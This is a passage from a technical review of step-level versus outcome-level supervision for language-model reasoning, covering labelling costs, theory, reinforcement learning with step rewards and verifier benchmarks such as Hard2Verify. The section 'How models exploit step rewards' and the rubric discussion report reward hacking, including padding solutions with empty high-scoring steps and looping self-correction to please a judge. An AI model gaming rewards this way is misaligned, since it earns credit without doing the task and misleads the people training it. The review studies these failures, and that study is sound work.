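When there is no easy way to check the answer, most of the difference in effort between step labels and whole-solution labels disappears. Lightman and colleagues point out that deciding whether such a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A reader has to check every step of a sound proof for either kind of label. On a flawed proof, a reader who only needs a verdict can stop at any serious error, even if it isn't the first, but this probably saves little work. Labeling the steps after the first error still takes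 extra work.

The need for expert annotators also raises labeling costs outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues note that human labels for long traces cost more in law and medicine, so work in those fields often relies on labels from language models.

### Sampling continuations

Automatic labelling can replace the human reader with extra sampling. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe the Monte Carlo method that two earlier projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, had used:

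1. Give a language model the question and the first t steps of the trace.
2. Have it finish the solution k times.
3. Check each final answer against the reference.
4. Record the fraction that are correct.

The Monte Carlo label for step t is therefore

c_t = (continuations from step t that reach the correct answer) / k.

If two out of three continuations reach the correct answer, the label is 0.67. A PRM can train on this fraction, called a soft label, or on a hard label, which usually marks the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

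With 16 continuations per step, labelling a 10-step trace takes 160 continuations and 160 answer checks. An outcome label for the same trace takes one check and no new text. Continuations from early steps are longer because more of the solution remains to be written. If every completed solution has 10 steps, the continuations add up to 720 steps of new text, 72 times the length of the original trace. For a 40-step trace, they add up to 12,480 steps, or 312 times its length.

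Luo and colleagues reduce the amount of sampling with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error in a trace because labels up to that point are enough to train a PRM. It starts from a trace with a suspected error and samples continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this halving until it reaches a single step. In one example, the success rates of continuations after steps 4, 6 and 7 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the search places the first error at step 7.

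For a trace of M steps, this binary search needs about k log₂ M continuations instead of kM.

| Trace length | Every step, 16 continuations each | Binary search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 160 | 64 |
| 40 steps | 640 | 96 |

The saving depends on every probe being right. If the model happens to recover from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and does not return to the first. Labelling every step separately would limit the effect of a wrong probe to one label.

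OmegaPRM also stores its continuations in a tree, so that one search can start from a continuation produced by another. With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 training examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces, for which binary search needs 4 probes instead of 16. That is only a fourfold reduction, so much of the gain must come from elsewhere, probably from reusing continuations. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics problems with images, also uses tree search.

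Proofs are still laborious to label because both methods need a reference answer, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Someone would have to read each continuation of a proof to check it.

### Success rates and correctness

A Monte Carlo label measures the chance of success from a step, which depends on both the step and the model writing the continuations. Suppose the model recovers from a faulty step in one problem 10% of the time, and finishes a much harder problem from a sound step only 10% of the time. Both steps have a true success rate of 0.1, so sampling more continuations cannot show which one is faulty.

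Hard labels have the same problem. A step is marked correct if at least one continuation succeeds, and with eight continuations each of these two steps has a 57% chance of that. Using 16 continuations raises the chance to 81%, which makes the label more accurate for the sound step but less accurate for the faulty one.

More continuations make the estimated success rate more precise, but slowly. At a true rate of 0.5, eight continuations give a standard error of about 0.18, and halving that error takes 32. Zhang and colleagues used eight and argue that using more might not be worth it. When they varied how many successes were required for a positive hard label, requiring only one produced the best PRM.

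Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on their unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better once they had removed doubtful examples. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels did better, with 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Their test set was small, and they had filtered out only the questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

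### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues (January 2025) compared PRMs trained on three sources of step labels. The Monte Carlo and LLM-judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The human labels came from PRM800K. F1 on *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts one with no errors.

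| Label source | Training samples | *ProcessBench* F1 | Accuracy in best-of-eight selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. Their advantage was greatest on hard problems, although the labelled solutions were all to MATH problems. On OlympiadBench, the F1 scores were 50.7 for human labels, 39.4 for judge labels and 19.4 for Monte Carlo labels. Monte Carlo labels did best on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with an F1 score of 74.0. A capable model rarely fails on such easy problems when it continues from a correct step, so repeated failure is probably a good sign of an error.

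The Monte Carlo and judge labels can be compared directly because they cover the same solutions. The human labels were for solutions by a different model, so some of their advantage could come from the solutions themselves. The order reverses for best-of-eight selection, but the three sources are only one percentage point apart on that test.

A result from Luo and colleagues seems to favour automatic labels. They used PRMs to weight votes among 64 solutions per MATH500 problem, all from a version of Gemini Pro. Voting reached 69.4% accuracy with the PRM trained on OmegaPRM labels and 67.6% with the one trained on PRM800K. This is compatible with the *ProcessBench* result, because the task was to choose answers, and an estimate of eventual success is well suited to that. The OmegaPRM data may also have helped because it came from Gemini's own solutions.

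Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data passed this consensus filter. A PRM trained on that 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter saves training time but requires more labelling, since every solution needs both kinds of label and most solutions are then discarded.

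### Newer ways to cut the cost

Labelling with a language model can still take a lot of computation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* that the labels for Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM took more than 2³⁴ generated tokens (about 17 billion). They estimate that the labels for UniversalPRM, which relies on majority votes among LLM judges, took more than 2³² (about 4 billion).

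ActPRM collects labels only for solutions on which the PRM's predictions are uncertain. The PRM has several output heads on one shared network that each score a step. ActPRM sends a solution to the judge if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is not confident enough or the heads' scores differ too much. It leaves all other solutions out of training. Unlike the selection used for PRM800K, this requires no reference answer.

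On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM used half the labels and matched training on the fully labelled set, with an F1 of 67.3 on *ProcessBench*. Duan and colleagues then applied it to more than a million solutions and labelled the 60% it selected. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 75.0, compared with 74.3 for UniversalPRM and 73.5 for Zhang and colleagues' PRM. It used an estimated 20% of UniversalPRM's labelling budget and 6% of that for Zhang and colleagues' PRM.

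Selection may not fully explain the results of those last two comparisons, because the judges also differed. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B. Zhang and colleagues had found that a preview version of that model scored 71.5 on *ProcessBench*, while their own judge scored 61.2. The experiment on 100,000 solutions is better evidence for selection, because it used the same judge throughout. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling during reinforcement learning, where the model keeps changing as the labels arrive.

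Deriving step scores from outcome labels also saves money. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, train a verifier on final answers alone, then use its confidence at each step to label the steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which also derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates its reward model as the reasoning model trains. These methods avoid a separate round of step labelling, but their scores can be poor at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs of this type, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, and both had an F1 of about 31 on *ProcessBench*.

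When there is no reference answer, a model can check the same solution several times. *ScalePRM* (2025) creates step labels this way, without human labels. The repeated checks take more computing and can reduce random mistakes, but they can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Formal checkers can label steps without relying on a model's judgment. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduces FoVer, which converts each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to test whether it is valid. For grade-school mathematics, FoVer writes formal statements for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The PRM trains on these formal traces and then has to generalize to ordinary language.

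*LeanPRM* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended proofs, where answer checks and Monte Carlo labels are unavailable. Its step labels come from the proof checker Lean, but the trained verifier reads only natural language, so users don't have to formalise proofs. Lean is highly reliable, but the formal version of a step may not mean the same as the original, so Lean could accept a bad step or reject a good one.

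### Running the evaluator

Labels are a one-time expense, but an evaluator also uses compute each time it scores a trace. Lee and colleagues measured this for the four types of reward model on traces from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering MMLU-Pro questions.

| Evaluator | Seconds per trace |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.0005 |
| Discriminative PRM | 0.0005 |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 |
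| Generative PRM | 0.0306 |

Scoring every step adds no measurable time for the discriminative models. The ORM and PRM each process the trace once, and the PRM outputs a score at the end of each step as it goes. The generative models are about 60 to 110 times slower because they generate critiques one token at a time, and Lee and colleagues sampled ten critiques per trace. At these speeds, scoring all 248,836 traces in the Llama test set would take about two minutes with either discriminative model, 2.1 hours with the generative PRM and 3.9 hours with the generative ORM.

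The generative PRM is 1.87 times as fast as the generative ORM because it stops at the first step it rejects. On a trace it accepts, it has to write a verdict on every step, so it saves no time by stopping early. Its speed advantage should therefore shrink as the traces improve.

Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B write the same number of training critiques for the generative PRM and the generative ORM, but a smaller share of the PRM critiques passed the label filter. Each usable critique therefore took about 3.6 attempts for the PRM and two for the ORM.

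Prompting a general model as a judge requires no training, but each judgement can be long. Pandit and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response on *Hard2Verify*. Longer reasoning clearly improved step verdicts there, but majority votes over many short attempts did not.

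## How much more does a step label teach than an outcome label?

When a program can check the final answer, an outcome label takes almost no effort to produce, so a step label has to provide much more information to justify the extra effort. Theoretical estimates of the difference range from a modest factor to an exponential one, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to write solutions like those that earned high rewards. A policy is the model's rule for choosing its next step.

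### Recovering step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The learner starts with a fixed set of equal-length traces written by an earlier policy. It receives a reward for every step under step supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

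Their method fills in the missing step rewards. From a class of M candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards r₁, …, r_H come closest to adding up to the recorded totals, by minimising the sum over all traces of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H − R)².

Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates.

Step rewards can be wrong even when their total is right. If the estimate is 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for the next, the errors cancel. But suppose many traces reach and leave the same intermediate state by different routes. For the totals to be right for every pairing of a route in with a route out, all the routes in must share roughly the same error, and all the routes out must share the opposite one. The estimated totals will then still be right when a new policy combines these routes differently.

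With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / N),

where N is the number of traces and C measures how well they cover the new policy's behaviour. For a fixed accuracy, the bound on N grows as H³ × C. Going from 5 steps to 20 therefore multiplies it by 64 if C stays the same.

The rewards in this theorem need not be correctness labels. A right-or-wrong answer fits the framework if the last step gets the whole reward, but then the step rewards add no information to the outcome label. If each correct step earns one point instead, the pens trace scores 4 out of 5, which you can't learn from checking the answer alone.

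### What the coverage assumption means

The coverage measure C is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step from a state to how often the data contain that step from that state. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each either left or right, and the state is just the step number. The steps in the data were chosen at random, and the new policy always goes left. At each step, the policy goes left twice as often as in the data, so C is 2. Each trace in the data has a one in 2²⁰ chance of being all left, so comparing whole traces gives a ratio of about a million. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio, C, is enough for outcome supervision.

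This advantage largely disappears for language models, because the state is normally all the text so far. Two traces that differ at step 1 never share a later state, and by step 20 the state contains almost the whole trace, so C also rises to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action. In the worst case, the number of traces needed with step rewards also grows with C, so neither kind of supervision has a useful guarantee. The theorem is more informative for tasks such as robotics, where a compact state can summarize the past.

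### An estimate of the saving

A verifier decides whether a trace reaches the right answer. According to Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), training a verifier on traces of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. The formula gives a ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

The advantage depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, meaning that two models can have the same distribution of final answers but different intermediate steps. If the steps add no information beyond the answer, the advantage disappears. For example, two models might both answer the pens question correctly 80% of the time, with one failing mostly at the multiplication and the other at the subtraction. Their outcome counts would look alike, but step labels would soon distinguish them.

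Guo correctly argues that this result is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. The theorem's bound allows polynomial factors, so it permits a ratio of n/ln n, which grows more slowly than n. The results also concern different tasks, since one learner produces a policy and the other a verifier.

However, the ratio does not follow from the bounds in the thesis. Guo's upper bound on the verifier's error with step labels is d × n × ln(T/n) / T, where T is the number of examples, n is the number of steps, and d measures the complexity of the models being judged. The lower bound with outcome labels is d × n × ln T / T. These bounds differ only by a factor of ln T / ln(T/n), which is about 1.5 for 20 steps and 10,000 examples. The figures of 6.7 and 21.7 are therefore predictions from an unproved formula.

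Guo's experiment better supports a saving of roughly this size. On MATH, where traces averaged 14.3 steps, reducing the verifier's error to 15% took 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after adjusting for mistakes in the step labels. But one average length can't establish how the ratio grows with trace length, and n/3 would fit this result equally well.

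If one trace with step labels is as useful for training as 4.8 traces with outcome labels, step labels save work only if labelling every step of a trace takes less than 4.8 times as much work as labelling its outcome. They don't save work when answers are easy to check, since Monte Carlo labelling can take hundreds of continuations per trace. They could for proofs, where a reader has to go through the steps for either kind of label.

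### Labels at every k-th step

A developer could also label only some of the steps. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyses labels at every k-th step, which range from almost full step supervision at k = 1 to outcome supervision once k reaches the length of the trace. The analysis treats a trace as a chain of abstract states, such as "sound so far" and "contains an error", where each state depends only on the one before it.

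An outcome label gives less information about a step the further that step is from the end, because later steps can repair a broken trace or spoil a sound one. Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of repairing the trace if it is broken, and the same chance of spoiling it if it is sound. The signal, a statistical measure of how much outcomes differ between good and bad steps, then falls to 81% of its strength after one later step and 12% after ten. Much more of the signal survives if mistakes are never repaired and sound traces rarely break.

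Let η be the largest share of the signal that can survive a step, Δ² the initial difference between the two possibilities, and g the number of steps to the next label. Telling a good step from a bad one with total error ε then takes at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^g × Δ²)

outcomes. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, labels at the end can reach back about 109 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon.

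An intermediate label shortens the distance the signal travels. For a 100-step trace with η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, the bound for the earliest point is about 3 × 10¹⁶ outcomes, ignoring the factor for ε. Labels at steps 25, 50 and 75 reduce it to about 75,000. Even spacing is best if every step loses the same share of the signal. Otherwise, the labels should be closer together where the loss is greater. To keep the required number of traces polynomial in the trace length H, the number of intermediate labels must grow at least in proportion to H/ln H.

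This exponential gap is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because Emadi considers processes in which coverage worsens exponentially with length. The lower bound also counts only the information in the outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a learner that reads the traces, works out which late states lead to success, and reasons backwards to the earlier ones.

Emadi tested the horizon formula on artificial chains with known values of η. With 1,000 samples, the accuracy of attributing outcomes to a step fell to chance at or before the predicted horizon. In 20-step chains, three evenly spaced checkpoints gave 40–47% lower worst-case error than the other placements tested. These tests support the mathematics, but applying it to a language model requires estimating η for that model and task. Emadi cites one sign of the effect in practice from the 2024 work on VinePPO, where networks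 trained on outcomes to predict a solution's chance of success gave almost constant predictions for early steps.

### Training on step and outcome rewards

Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison in 2022, using mathematical word problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises their finding that outcome supervision used labels efficiently but often led to unreliable reasoning, while step supervision substantially reduced errors in the traces. The value of step labels therefore depended on whether the goal was a correct answer or sound reasoning.

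Palandye and colleagues ran their own comparison of outcome and step rewards, training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several attempts at each question, in this case five, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the fraction of steps that matched the calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three other runs used weighted averages of the two rewards.

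| Training reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions | Valid traces in a sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None (answers without reasoning) | 33.13% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.30% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |

The model trained only on the step reward gave the most correct answers, but it had the smallest share of valid traces on the 45 sampled questions. The abstract reports higher step validity for this model, but in the sample 64% of its steps matched the reference, against 77% for the outcome-only model. Its traces also deviated most from the reference length, by 6.49 steps on average, and often contained contradictions. Adding a small outcome reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but produced much better traces.

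One explanation for the accuracy gap is that partial credit helps a weak model learn from questions on which all five attempts fail. The "steps only" reward also contained information about the answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces it.

These results come from one small model, with a single training run for each reward. With 1,319 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two accuracies a standard error of about two percentage points, and repeated training would add more variation. The ten-point gap between the steps-only and outcome-only rewards is well above that standard error. The 4.5-point drop from adding 10% step reward to the outcome reward is less certain, although Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The gain over the untrained model is hard to interpret because that model answered without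 writing out its reasoning.

Averaging over steps also dilutes serious errors, just as the mean does in aggregation. Emadi describes a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. On 100-step problems it averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions are free of errors. Rewarding only flawless solutions fixes this but slows early learning. At 95% accuracy per step, the learning signal for a 100-step solution is only 0.6% as strong as with the additive reward. Emadi proposes starting with the additive reward and gradually shifting to the stricter one as the model improves.

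### How models exploit step rewards

The step reward in that experiment came from reference solutions. Without reference steps, a PRM can supply the scores, but training the policy to maximise those scores also pushes it towards whatever the PRM overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used PRM scores as the reward for whole solutions and found that these scores rose during training while the answer-check scores stayed flat. When the reward is the minimum or product of the step scores, a single biased score can change the reward for the entire solution. The PRM they examined was also less reliable on harder problems. On DAPO-MATH, a difficult training set, many correct solutions received low product scores.

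Even perfectly accurate step scores can be misleading if the reward adds them up. Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. After each of three steps, its chance of success is 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in a wrong solution, and 0.3, 0.4 and 1 in a right one. The wrong solution has the higher sum, 1.8 against 1.7. Adding the changes in the chance of success instead gives −0.5 for the wrong solution and +0.5 for the right one, because the intermediate values cancel.

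Jia and colleagues prove more generally that rewarding each step's change in expected success, known as its advantage, preserves the best policy. Rewarding the success rate itself can instead lead to a policy whose expected reward is at least one third lower than the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Monte Carlo labels estimate success rates, so the scores of a PRM trained on them need to be converted to step-to-step changes before they serve as additive rewards.

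### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Outcome rewards are harder to exploit when the answer check is reliable, but they often provide no signal on hard problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so if every attempt fails, all the differences are zero. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

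VeriGate uses a PRM only for groups in which every attempt is wrong. If some attempts are correct and others are not, training relies on the answer check alone. When the PRM is used, each step receives credit equal to its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 become credits of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation.

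Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also prove that the training signal does not change if the policy shifts or rescales all the credits for a problem equally, which prevents one kind of reward hacking but not others. For example, if step scores are positive, adding two empty steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 each raises the credit of every earlier step in that attempt by 1.8, while the other attempts gain nothing. Using the PRM only on failed groups limits how often such padding can help, but on hard problems most groups fail.

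### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* uses both step and outcome signals for every solution, to avoid reinforcing wrong steps in correct solutions and penalising right steps in incorrect ones. Its method, SRaR, gives a language-model judge a checklist, or rubric, for each problem. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing correct and flawed solutions. Some items add credit for sound reasoning or useful extra checks, and others deduct credit for known mistakes.

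The judge decides which items apply and assigns each to a step. SRaR adds up the credit for each step and compares it with the credit for the same-numbered step in other attempts. It then adds the result to the ordinary outcome signal for the tokens in that step. Without the comparison across attempts, training collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the fourth steps of two attempts may do unrelated things.

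SRaR and its baseline, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), both use rubrics, but SRaR gives credit for individual steps while RaR gives each whole response a single score. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of step-level credit. SRaR raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over RaR by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025 competition problems, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

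The whole-response rubric also encouraged reward hacking. It rewarded visible self-correction, so the model learned to rewrite and recheck its work repeatedly, often without finishing. This happened in 48.1% of attempts on AIME 2025 with RaR and 26.5% with SRaR. SRaR keeps the rubric score separate from the outcome score when it calculates group averages, and the paper argues that this removes the incentive to loop. But the rubric score still contributes to the final training signal, so a model can still gain by writing what the judge scores highly.

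## How precisely can each method locate an error?

Giving credit to individual steps only helps training if the evaluator can tell which steps are wrong. Researchers test this ability with three tasks:

- Whole-solution judgement: does the solution contain any error?
- Step labelling: is each step right or wrong?
- First-error localisation: which step is the earliest wrong one, if there is one?

Each task requires more precision than the one before. Suppose a nine-step solution goes wrong at step 4, and every later step builds on the mistake. A verifier that approves steps 1 to 4 and rejects steps 5 to 9 correctly judges the whole solution to be wrong and labels eight of the nine steps correctly. But it gets no credit for locating the first error, because it identifies step 5 instead of step 4.

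### Balanced F1

The usual score for all three tasks is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a is the verifier's accuracy on correct items and b its accuracy on incorrect ones, then

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier can't score well by approving almost everything. On the *Hard2Verify* benchmark, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 approved 98.2% of the correct steps but caught only 14.1% of the wrong ones. The average of these accuracies is 56.2%, while balanced F1 is 24.7%.

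The *ProcessBench* F1 scores given earlier are balanced F1 for locating the first error. On a flawed solution, a verifier can fail by accepting the solution or by flagging the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of mistake. Balanced F1 counts them alike, although a verifier that flags the wrong step has at least rejected a bad solution.

### The results on Hard2Verify

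*ProcessBench*, from December 2024, tests only first-error localisation. Most of its problems have a single final answer, and Pandit and colleagues estimate that only 10.3% are open-ended. *Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, supports all three tasks because it labels every step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 problems. The published percentages imply that 42 of the solutions had no errors and 158 had at least one.

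Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. These are the balanced F1 scores for some of them:

| Verifier | Whole solution | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

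Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the PRM in the table, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, so its first-error score fell by more than half on the harder problems. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and it correctly located the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

Pandit and colleagues compare these scores with 50, which a verifier would get by being right on half of the flawless solutions and half of the flawed ones. That baseline is fair for yes-or-no verdicts but too high for locating the first error. A verifier that tossed a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution had an error, then picked a step at random, would find the right step in about 6% of flawed solutions and have a balanced F1 of about 10. The PRM's 37.3 is poor but well above that.

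The PRM's score is also less certain than the others. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 18 flawless and 82 flawed solutions rather than the full 200, perhaps because Pandit and colleagues used the rest to tune its threshold. With only 18 flawless solutions, one verdict changes the accuracy on them by 5.6 points. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the fall from 78.3.

Weak verifiers mostly failed by approving wrong steps. From the strongest prompted model to the weakest, accuracy on wrong steps dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on correct steps rose towards 100%. Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B approved that step too.

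How well a verifier catches errors also depends on which model wrote the solution. When the three models that wrote solutions acted as verifiers, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. A verifier's score on one model's errors may therefore poorly predict its score on another's.

Longer reasoning greatly improved gpt-oss-120B's step score, which rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort.

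### Right verdict, wrong step

Pandit and colleagues derived the whole-solution scores in the table from each verifier's step labels, counting a solution as rejected if any label was negative. This is more forgiving than scoring the labels themselves, because a verifier can reject a flawed solution by labeling any step negative, even a sound one.

GPT-5's step labels led to the rejection of 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the actual first error in only 107. The gap between step-level and solution-level results is even larger for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which caught 22% of wrong steps but rejected 78% of flawed solutions. Flawed solutions often contain several wrong steps, and rejecting one step is enough to reject the solution.

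The rule is harsher on flawless solutions because of the false alarms discussed earlier, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 42.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also uses *Hard2Verify* but asks the verifier directly whether the whole proof is correct. This tests a whole-chain judge, while the score derived from step labels tests how well those labels combine into a verdict. The two scores are not interchangeable, even though both describe whole solutions.

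### Two ways to ask for the first error

A verifier can identify the first error directly, or it can label every step so that a program can find the first negative label. When Pandit and colleagues compared the two methods, labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the scores of some weaker models. They suggest that labelling makes a model check each step more closely, which helps models that are good enough to judge the steps.

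Gemini's results look different when the reported percentages are converted into counts. In each cell below, the first number is for the direct question and the second is for labelling every step.

| Verifier | Flawless solutions accepted, of 42 | First errors found, of 158 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33, 36 | 99, 107 | 69.7, 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22, 34 | 83, 81 | 52.5, 62.8 |
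| gpt-oss-20B | 22, 38 | 63, 67 | 45.3, 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37, 41 | 48, 32 | 45.2, 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39, 41 | 19, 10 | 21.3, 11.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found two fewer errors when it labelled every step, so its whole improvement came from accepting 12 more flawless solutions. Asking a model for the first incorrect step, unlike asking it to label every step, may suggest that there is an error, even though the prompt allows the answer "none". All five models accepted more flawless solutions when they labelled every step. This helped the models that had been raising many false alarms, but Seed-OSS-36B and GPT-4.1, which already accepted nearly everything, became even more lenient. Only GPT-5 clearly improved at both finding errors and accepting flawless solutions.

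Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each verifier. The counts also suggest choosing a prompt by whether missed errors or false alarms would do more harm, since Gemini found errors just as well when it answered directly and did worse only in marking more correct work as wrong.

### Scores for newer models

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al.) tested models from 2026 on the step-labelling task. A step counted as rejected if a model cited it for a defect of at least minor severity.

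| Model | Balanced F1 on steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

These scores suggest little progress since 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 83.1 that its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved when it labelled every step. The change of prompt probably explains part of the gap. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier mistake, but a model listing defects may cite only the step where the mistake arose. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, because 81.7% of the steps it cited were wrong but it cited only 62.5% of all wrong steps. However, the prompt had little effect on GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original *Hard2Verify* prompt. Wang and colleagues did not report that comparison for the other models.

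Combining several judgements helped more than choosing a newer model. Debate among three samples of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single sample. Majority voting did badly because the judges seldom cited the same step. Across the groups of judges that Wang and colleagues tried, voting caught only 38–63% of wrong steps, although 86–93% of the steps it rejected were wrong. Rejecting every step that any judge had cited worked about as well as debate, so much of the benefit came from pooling different findings.

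A verifier can find most of the wrong steps overall and still miss an error in many solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore also reports coverage, the share of proofs in which the verifier finds every labelled error. Its method rewrites a proof as a set of modules and checks each one. On *Hard2Verify*, the method only matched the baseline's coverage.

A still newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did well on a looser test in November 2026. *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it to locate 3,197 errors in failed answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of 48 and confirmed 42, or 87.5%. This figure is not comparable with a first-error score. Every trace had already failed, so the test did not measure false alarms, and the two models might make the same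 mistakes.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error can be easier to see in isolation than in the middle of a long argument, although some errors are apparent only from their consequences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown them on their own.

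Suppose a model answering the pens question misreads giving away 5 pens as giving away 5 boxes, or 60 pens, in step 2. In step 3, it calculates 36 − 60 = −24. The subtraction is correct, and the error began in step 2. A hurried judge might still blame step 3, because a negative number of pens is obviously impossible.

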